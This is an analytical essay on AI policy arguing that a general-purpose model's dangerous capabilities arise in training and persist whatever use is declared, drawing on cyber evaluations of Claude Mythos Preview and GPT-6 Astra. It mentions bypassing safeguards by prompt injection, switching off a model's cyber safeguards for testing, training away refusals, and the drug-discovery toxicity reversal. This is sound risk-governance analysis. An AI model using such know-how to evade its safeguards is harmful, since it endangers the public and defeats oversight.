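# Why dangerous AI capability exists before anyone decides what a model is for

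## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products, such as chat assistants, coding tools and research agents. Developers make a model by training it, which means adjusting the program to fit very large amounts of data. Most of this work is usually finished before anyone has decided who will use the model and for what. But laws often classify technology by its use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

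Some people in AI policy argue that a legal release of this kind changes who is responsible for a model but not what the model can do. If training has already produced a dangerous ability, the model has it regardless of which customer the developer later signs. Whether this argument is right, and how much follows from it, depends a good deal on the order of events in a model's development and use, and on how we define a few terms that people tend to use loosely.

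### The life of a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers build these models. They first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model does this by predicting missing pieces of text. After each mistake, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. The developer owns the resulting weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model and alter it.

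Developers pretrain a model for no task beyond prediction itself, and they don't need to know who will adapt it later or why. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the defining feature of general-purpose AI.

Post-training then sharpens skills and shapes behaviour. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers have aims at this stage, such as making the model good at mathematics or code, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of further training on radiological images. But these aims do not yet give the model a purpose in the sense relevant to a statute, which is a particular use by a particular kind of user. Training a model to find errors in software, for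 example, does not settle whether it will be used to defend a bank's network or break into one.

Developers alternate post-training with testing. Testers find out what a model can do through elicitation, which means trying to bring out an ability with prompts, tools or further training. Developers also add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access, which block the use of an ability without removing it.

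Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model without offering it to the public. This is often the first real work a model does, and it is typically when the model first gets a purpose, because someone uses it for a particular task. The developer may later release the model, either by keeping the weights and selling access through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

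A model usually reaches users as part of a system that also includes an interface, filters and tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. Declared purposes mostly belong to systems, and the same weights can be used in a hospital's note-taking program and a navy's planning tool. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the AI Act also makes this distinction, with its provisions on general-purpose AI addressing models and the rest of the Act addressing systems. Wang and colleagues quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

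Other people then adapt the model by fine-tuning it, connecting it to their own data and giving it new tools, and the developer keeps updating it too. "The end of training" can therefore be ambiguous. It is best read as the end of whichever round of training produced the weights in question. That has to include post-training, because the *International AI Safety Report* says recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

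### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model could do if someone competent tried to get it to, even if no one ever does. A propensity is something the model tends to do by default. For example, a model may have the capability to write a working computer virus but a propensity to decline almost every time it is asked.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. They start from a standard formula in educational testing for the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task:

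P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. Propensities behave differently because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. For these, the researchers multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, to get a hill-shaped curve, so success is likely only within a band. In their example, a model that favours red must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will do so. In both cases the error comes from the preference, not from an inability to count.

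They then took six families of language models, shifted their tendencies in one direction or the other, and found that propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks. Capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The tendencies were mild (colour preference, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to make claims about things one does not know), so the experiment supports the distinction between capability and propensity but does not estimate danger. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test suite for AI agents, comes closer to doing so. It gives the agent simulated tools for high-risk work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation. The test records whether the agent tries to use a tool, so the agent does not need the dangerous skill itself.

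*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends eliciting capabilities to assess hazards, and assessing propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. The argument about exemptions concerns capability. A refusal is only a propensity, and people who hold the weights can try to train it away.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. This distinction complicates every claim about what a model cannot do. A model that produces a working exploit has the capability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have prompted it badly. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst that the model could do, as the Singapore Consensus states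 explicitly.

### Hazard and risk

The other pair of terms is older than the AI debate. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that grew out of disputes over nuclear power and similar technologies, define a hazard as a source of danger and risk as including the likelihood that the source turns into actual loss. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and someone who crosses on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small one. The ocean is the same in both cases. They write this, informally, as

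risk = hazard / safeguards

and draw from it that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. They count simple awareness among the safeguards: a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is safer than one who does not. That remark has a bearing on AI law, because testing is largely a way of acquiring awareness, and a rule that lifts a duty to test may take away a safeguard of exactly this kind.

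They formally define risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x), one for each thing that could go wrong, where s is the scenario, p is its probability and x is its consequence. The hazard is the same set without the probabilities, which leaves the pairs (s, x).

Sources define "hazard" and "risk" differently. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which would make the theft of a model a hazard in itself. TU Delft's teaching text *Definition of Risk* presents risk as the overlap of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so a dangerous thing carries no risk if nobody is exposed to it. The argument about exemptions depends on the sense of "hazard" in Kaplan and Garrick's ocean example. Applied to AI, a hazard is a capability that could cause serious harm, regardless of who has access to it, and risk is the hazard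 together with the chance that someone or something turns it into harm.

Even so, the hazard depends partly on conditions outside the model's weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly raise an actor's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. Those tools change, and so do defences. If hospitals acquire a good vaccine or software firms repair a class of flaws, the same weights become less hazardous. An exemption has no such effect, but the hazard stays the same only while those outside conditions do too.

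### The argument and what it leaves open

A purpose-based exemption releases an AI system from legal duties because of what people use it for. A capability-based duty applies whatever the use, because of what a model can do or what the law presumes it can do. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It has a military exemption and a category of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

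The argument against relying on the first kind of rule runs as follows.

1. Whatever dangerous capabilities a general-purpose model has are in place by the end of training, before anyone has settled its purposes.
2. Those capabilities persist through every later use of the model.
3. Harm can come through routes that no declared purpose controls: theft, leakage, misuse by insiders, accident, and reuse by others.
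4. An exemption changes legal duties and leaves the weights as they were.

Therefore exempting a use cannot remove the hazard.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and evidence could overturn either. For example, a model might acquire its most dangerous ability only when a customer fine-tunes it, or a developer might find a way to remove an ability permanently. Premise 4 is hardly open to dispute. Given these three premises, the conclusion follows almost by definition. A critic could fairly call it trivial, since nobody thought that exempting some uses of a model from the rules would change what the model can do.

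Premise 3 makes the conclusion important in practice. If harm could come only through the declared use, an army with good procedures might keep the risk very low, and the persistence of the hazard would matter little. But the army's procedures for its own use don't reduce the risk of harm through a stolen copy unless they also protect the copy.

Some opponents of the argument accept much of it, including that a model's capabilities exist before anyone decides its purposes. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare these models to a Swiss army knife and agree that developers don't know many of the uses beforehand. They conclude that the harms are not necessarily inherent in the technology and depend on what people do with it, as with a kitchen knife. Wang and colleagues also start from the absence of a purpose in training, and they recommend rules on use and impact.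 The knife comparison fails for theft, however. Someone who steals a knife gets one tool, and its owner will notice that it is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole range of its abilities while the owner still has them.

The stronger conclusion that no model should have any exemption at all needs premises of a different kind. The duties would have to reduce risk, not merely produce documents. The exempt body's own checks would have to be an inadequate substitute. There would have to be an assessor outside the team that builds or uses the model, with the access to test it, the standing to act on the result, and a way to work without exposing secrets whose loss could lead to deaths. And the gain in safety would have to be worth the delay, which a defence ministry and a safety regulator may weigh quite differently. Someone who trusts military testing, or who fears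 losing a war more than losing a model, can accept all four premises and still want the exemption.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the reasoning comes from a 2023 white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "frontier models" for highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The term excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program built to search for toxic molecules, for example, has a purpose from the start, and Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted regulation would suit it better. The argument about exemptions likewise barely applies to a model trained from scratch for a single military task.

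They saw three problems. The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after deployment, because no one can test for everything such a model might do. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is deployed, partly because whether an action is harmful may depend on context the developer never sees. For example, the same copywriting skill can produce a company's internal newsletter or propaganda. The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a model than to make one. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on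 several websites in breach of the terms.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded from the first problem that regulating easily identifiable users in a few safety-critical sectors may fail to prevent the harm, because it is hard to predict who will end up with a dangerous capability. The argument about exemptions is that if rules that apply only to named users miss some of the danger, then exempting a named user does not remove the danger either.

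The white paper also gives the main support for premise 3. Thieves can take a model before its developer deploys it, and developers use models internally before any wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for development as well as for release. One of their precedents is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, even if they never use or transfer them. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, and warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules and burden safety research.

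In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that threatened public safety on the scale they had in mind. In the Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their own evaluations, and that some say the same about cyberattacks. They also cite research in which leading language models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and helping with a protocol falls short of producing a weapon, but premise 1 no longer has to be about hypothetical models.

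### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see which parts of a risk an exemption can reach. Suppose a developer has one set of weights. It runs a public service on them, it has a defence customer, and there is a small chance each year that someone steals them. For each route by which harm could come, multiply the chance that someone gains access in a given year (A), the chance of misuse given access, with serious accidents counted in (M), and the harm if that happens (H). Then add up the routes:

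risk = Σ A × M × H

All the figures below are made up, and harm is in millions of euros.

| Route | A: access | M: misuse given access | H: harm | A × M × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1 | 0.004 | 500 | 2 |
| Defence customer | 1 | 0.002 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Theft | 0.01 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Suppose the legislature now exempts the defence customer. The exemption changes legal duties, but the numbers in the table change only if people behave differently as a result. If the customer drops some of its checks and M in the defence row doubles to 0.004, that row rises to 6 and the total to 12. If the armed forces instead test more carefully than the law required and M falls to 0.001, the row drops to 1.5 and the total to 7.5. The example doesn't show which is more likely. In either case, the public service contributes 2 and theft contributes 4, so the total would be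 6 even if the defence customer never made a mistake.

The theft row stays the same only as long as something else keeps the weights secure, which in this example could be the duties attached to the public service. If the developer closes the public service and sells only to the defence customer, the public row disappears. If the exemption then frees the model from every duty, including any duty to guard the weights, and the yearly chance of theft doubles to 0.02, the theft row rises to 8. The total is then 11, which is higher than at the start even though the model has fewer users. An exemption can therefore affect a route unrelated to the exempted use. It cannot lower H in any version of the example, because H depends on what the model can do and how well the world can absorb the damage.

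Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to this sum. They thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because this equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they held that a single number cannot convey a risk. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. In the original table, if no two of the events fall in the same year, the yearly chance of losing at least 500 million is 0.8 per cent, at least 1,500 million 0.4 per cent, and 2,000 million 0.2 per cent. Removing the defence row lowers the first two figures to 0.6 and 0.2 per cent, but the chance of the largest loss, which comes from theft, is still 0.2 per cent.

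## When does a dangerous capability appear, and does anyone have to intend it?

The argument's first premise is that a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities are in place by the end of training, before anyone has decided what the model is for. People who make this claim often add that a developer can end up with a dangerous model without intending to build one. The claim about timing doesn't depend on the one about intention, since a company could deliberately train a model to break into computers and still finish before it had any customers.

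Much of the best evidence on both comes from computer security, where testers can check whether an attack worked without anyone getting hurt.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner never allowed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times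 on the same task and got partway in another 29 attempts. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Two sets of notes on the Mythos Preview system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model), *Firefox 147* and *Section 3*, add details that qualify these numbers. There were 250 trials, so the success rates were 72.4 per cent and 0.8 per cent. But almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed them, Mythos Preview still got at least partway in 85.2 per cent of trials, but its rate of complete success fell to 4.4 per cent. So the figure of 181 mostly measures what the model could do with two promising flaws. The test was also easier than attacking a real browser because it left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that contains the damage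 from a break-in.

In a broader test, Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control of the program. With one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Bringing out this capability took very little skill from the user. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

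Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, because repairing a flaw requires understanding how the program fails, which is a large part of what an attacker needs to know.

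The order of events also fits the premise, because Anthropic decided who could use the model after seeing what it could do. In the system card, the company says the large increase in capabilities led it to decide against general release and to give the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

### Did Anthropic train for it after all?

The rival explanation is that Anthropic included many security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, and that these tasks produced most of the gain. The case is circumstantial but quite strong. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than devising one. The model can practise on an enormous amount of open-source software. A company that trains coding agents already has most of the infrastructure it would need, and one that tests its models for dangerous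 skills has exercises it could turn into training material.

Mythos Preview's scores improved enormously in security, a good deal in software engineering and less in most other areas. This pattern also suggests that somebody worked on its security skills, because a larger pretraining run tends to raise many skills modestly, while a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from work on that skill.

Anthropic, however, knows what it trained the model on, while outsiders are guessing. Still, because it says "explicitly", its statement could be honest even if the model had practised finding and repairing flaws for months, which is very close to training to write exploits. Something like this may well have happened.

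Several kinds of evidence would settle the matter. Anthropic could publish a list of the reinforcement-learning tasks, with the share that involved security, and the model's scores at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the ability to write exploits rose along with ordinary programming ability, that would favour Anthropic's account, while a jump when the security tasks were introduced would favour the rival one. The cleanest experiment would be to post-train the same pretrained model twice, once with the security tasks and once without, and compare the results. Outsiders could run a rougher version by training a smaller open-weight model intensively on security and seeing how close it came to Mythos Preview.

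A little of the checkpoint evidence is public. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close in cyber ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A good part of the improvement therefore came late in the model's development. This fits the rival explanation, because the late stages are mostly post-training, but post-training also includes general coding practice.

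The timing claim hardly depends on which account is right. If Anthropic's account is correct, any developer that builds a model good enough at programming will also get one that is good at cyberattacks, whatever the developer intended. If the rival account is correct, Anthropic did intend the model to have this skill, but that is different from deciding what the model would be used for.

The rival account does challenge the premise in another way. If some well-chosen practice can turn an ordinary coding model into an expert attacker, a customer or a stranger who had downloaded the weights could supply it. The dangerous capability would then appear after the original developer had finished, and for a purpose that someone had already chosen.

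### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and plotted the models on it over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. According to Epoch AI, this looked reasonable at the time because some of the comparisons used the early checkpoint and both models were already close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks.

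The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, and Epoch AI is much less sure that there was a jump in how well they find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of its models to people who searched for flaws, so the rise may partly reflect how hard people were looking. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but if the claim is even partly right, some of this capability existed before it was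 widely noticed in April, and few people had paid to bring it out.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert level, where no model had succeeded at all before April 2025. The second kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control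 system.

The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Eight months later, AISI reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. AISI wanted to see whether models could find an attack path through a company network that had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted weakness (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’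 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, at $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure a capability but doesn't show what the public could get from the same models. The range again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private testing company Irregular reached a more cautious verdict. The model found and exploited serious flaws in various targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, and it scored 52 per cent for evading detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results may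 be compatible, because the targets were different and nobody was watching for intruders in AISI's network. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's tests would have thought the model less dangerous than someone who had seen only AISI's.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, then called Astra, helps date the capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that tests over the previous few days had left it unable to rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Astra was still in development, and OpenAI paused internal activities involving it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.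 On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. It still had not released the model.

"By the end of training" is a cautious phrase, because a model can become dangerous while its developer is still working on it. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule the capability out to being satisfied that the model had it, and the model presumably had it throughout that period.

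### Could anyone have predicted it?

Researchers have an older dispute about whether large models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody can therefore predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Anthropic's researchers also say that the skills of Mythos Preview "emerged", but they mean that nobody trained for them. An ability can be intended but unpredicted, or predicted but unintended.

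Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, and only a perfect answer earns credit. The chance of credit is then p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that chance rises from about 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent. On a graph, the model appears to learn the task all at once, but giving credit for each part would show steady progress.

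AISI's April results show the same thing on a small scale. Mythos Preview took over the entire network in three in ten attempts, while the best earlier model never did. The average number of steps completed rose less abruptly, from 16 out of 32 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

Whether an attacker's skill grew smoothly matters less for harm than for warning. An attack that stops halfway may do little damage, so complete success is often the right measure of danger. But partial scores can show that a model is getting close to a dangerous capability. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 got at least partway in 15.2 per cent of trials even though it almost never finished.

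Researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities really exist. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), has a section on the question, but it also describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks that are hard to foresee from smaller models. The recent record in cybersecurity suggests that people can predict that capabilities will improve but are bad at predicting when. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded that trend.

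The best-known example of a capability that nobody intended comes from drug discovery software rather than a language model. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes software that a small pharmaceutical company used to propose new molecules as possible medicines. The software scored each candidate, rewarding predicted effect on a disease and penalizing predicted toxicity. For a conference on weapons control, the company's researchers reversed the penalty so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents that had not been in its training data. These were predictions, and the researchers made none of the substances, which would have been much harder.

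The company had trained the software to recognize toxicity in order to keep patients safe, and that training made the reversal possible. Someone had to intend the misuse, but the capability arose without anyone needing to intend it, and was exposed by changing which answers the program scored as good. The software was a narrow tool with a declared, benevolent purpose, so a regulator who had classified it by that purpose would have had no reason to worry.

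### What people add after training

The main objection to the first premise is that much of what a model can do comes from work people do after training it. They give it tools such as a web browser or a calculator, write agent software that lets it work through a long task in many steps, let it reason longer before answering, and fine-tune it on examples of a particular job. If this work matters enough, the capability isn't really in place when training ends.

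Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much it matters. Different improvements show up on different tests, so they needed a common unit, and they chose the computing power used in training. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C and measure its score. Add the improvement and measure again. Then estimate C′, the amount of computing that a developer would have needed to reach the higher score by training alone. The compute-equivalent gain is

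CEG = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues' clearest example is Toolformer, a fairly small model with 6.7 billion weights. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering program. With these tools, it beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing to train, so on those tests the tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computing would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computing used for Toolformer's pretraining.

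Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Nobody has shown that the Toolformer ratios hold for a model that expensive. If they did, someone could spend $50,000 on fine-tuning and get performance on a few kinds of task that would otherwise have required a training run costing more than $1 billion.

Other techniques gave gains of a similar size. Several of them need no further training and cost more only when the model runs.

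| Technique | Gain (CEG) | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Web browser (WebGPT) | more than 13 on one test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Agent software (LATS) | more than 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 |
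| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second program | more than 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues worked only from other people's published results, and they don't have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. More training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas giving it a calculator only helps with sums. One method of fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Even so, the overall finding seriously undermines the idea that a model's abilities are fixed when training ends. It also means many more people can add to a model than could have trained it.

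Their remedy is a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability that people currently consider dangerous. Suppose a skill becomes dangerous in models trained with an amount of computing T, and later improvements raise that skill as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with only a fifth of T could then become dangerous after its developer had tested it and found it safe.

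AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, provides more recent measurements. To compare models over time, AISI limits each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. According to the report, this limit and AISI's simple agent software lead it to understate what the models can do. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. The weights and the task were the same both times, so only the limit had held GPT-5.5 back on that task. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would keep improving with more.

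Extra effort helps some models more than others. In a chart of AISI's results on "The Last Ones", reproduced in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, older models such as GPT-4o soon stop making progress however many tokens they use, while the newest ones keep improving steeply past a million. Davidson and colleagues similarly noticed in 2023 that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, and that many improvements only work once a model is large enough.

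Tools and longer reasoning draw on capability that the model already gained in training. GPT-4o would not finish AISI's cyber range even if an army or a criminal gang gave it unlimited tokens.

The answer is weaker for fine-tuning, which changes the weights and can teach a model new things. It is weaker still if the rival account of Mythos Preview is right and concentrated practice can turn an ordinary model into an expert attacker. How much practice this takes and how good the model has to be beforehand are open questions, and the premise depends on them more than its defenders usually admit.

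### One model, tested twice

The May 2026 report also describes AISI's tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had provided. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier one. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts on "The Last Ones" succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. But the success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests that the later checkpoint is more capable, as does Epoch AI's comparison of the early and April versions across other benchmarks. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

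Davidson and colleagues studied gains from giving existing weights better tools, whereas before the retest Anthropic had changed the weights themselves and kept the model's name. A test result therefore applies to one particular set of weights, and a law that depended on whether "Claude Mythos Preview" had passed a test would be ambiguous.

Measured capability can vary even for a single set of weights. OpenAI said Astra had reached the Critical level, but only "with the right tools and access", and the benchmark scores it published came from a restricted version for security work, not the default one.

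### The premise reworded

The first premise was too strong as it stood. A version that fits the evidence would be:

1. Training sets most of what later effort can bring out of a general-purpose model, and it usually does so before anyone has settled the model's purposes.

"Most" is a judgement, since nobody has measured the share. It seems reliable for broad abilities, such as completing a long attack, where weak models get stuck whatever help they have. It is less reliable for narrow skills that a small set of well-chosen examples might teach. The premise also no longer includes a claim about intention, because it doesn't need one. Whether or not Anthropic trained its model to write exploits, the model could write them before the company had decided who should have it.

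The rewording makes testing harder. A test shows what testers got one set of weights to do with a certain amount of effort at the time. The result goes out of date when the developer trains the model further, but also when someone builds better agent software or runs the model for longer, even if the weights haven't changed. So a single assessment before release cannot settle what the model will be able to do later. Somebody has to repeat it, and the people best placed to know when are often the ones who made the change. If that is a customer whom the law has exempted, others may never find out.

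## Does the capability stay when a model is restricted to safe uses?

Better tools and further training can make a model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it. Developers also try to remove dangerous abilities from a model before handing it to a customer. If they could do this reliably, the argument's second premise, that such abilities persist through every later use, would be false.

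Suppose a hospital wants a model for writing up patients' notes, and the model can also write exploits and knows virology that could help someone make a weapon. The developer can restrict the hospital's use by contract and control who logs in. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the weights, which researchers call unlearning. Because the model has already been trained, leaving the relevant material out of the training data would mean training another one.

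### Contracts, filters and refusals

A contract that limits a hospital to using a model for note-taking doesn't change the model's weights. Neither do identity checks or the separate programs, called filters, that block dangerous requests and answers. These measures can reduce risk a great deal, but they only restrict access to the capability. When AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the model broke into a simulated company network without further training.

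Attackers can also bypass the measures. In the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate fell across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

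A developer has to change a model's weights to make it refuse requests, but the change is fairly shallow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review earlier research and conclude that a capability is "extremely hard to remove" once a pretrained model has it. In their account, pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training brings them out in a usable form. A model that has learned to refuse still has the capability, and a customer who finds the refusals inconvenient, as an army might, can ask for a version without them.

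### Unlearning

Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which the developer trains the finished model further to make it worse at one subject while keeping it good at everything else. Some methods called unlearning are really filters, because they leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, separates these methods from those that update the weights.

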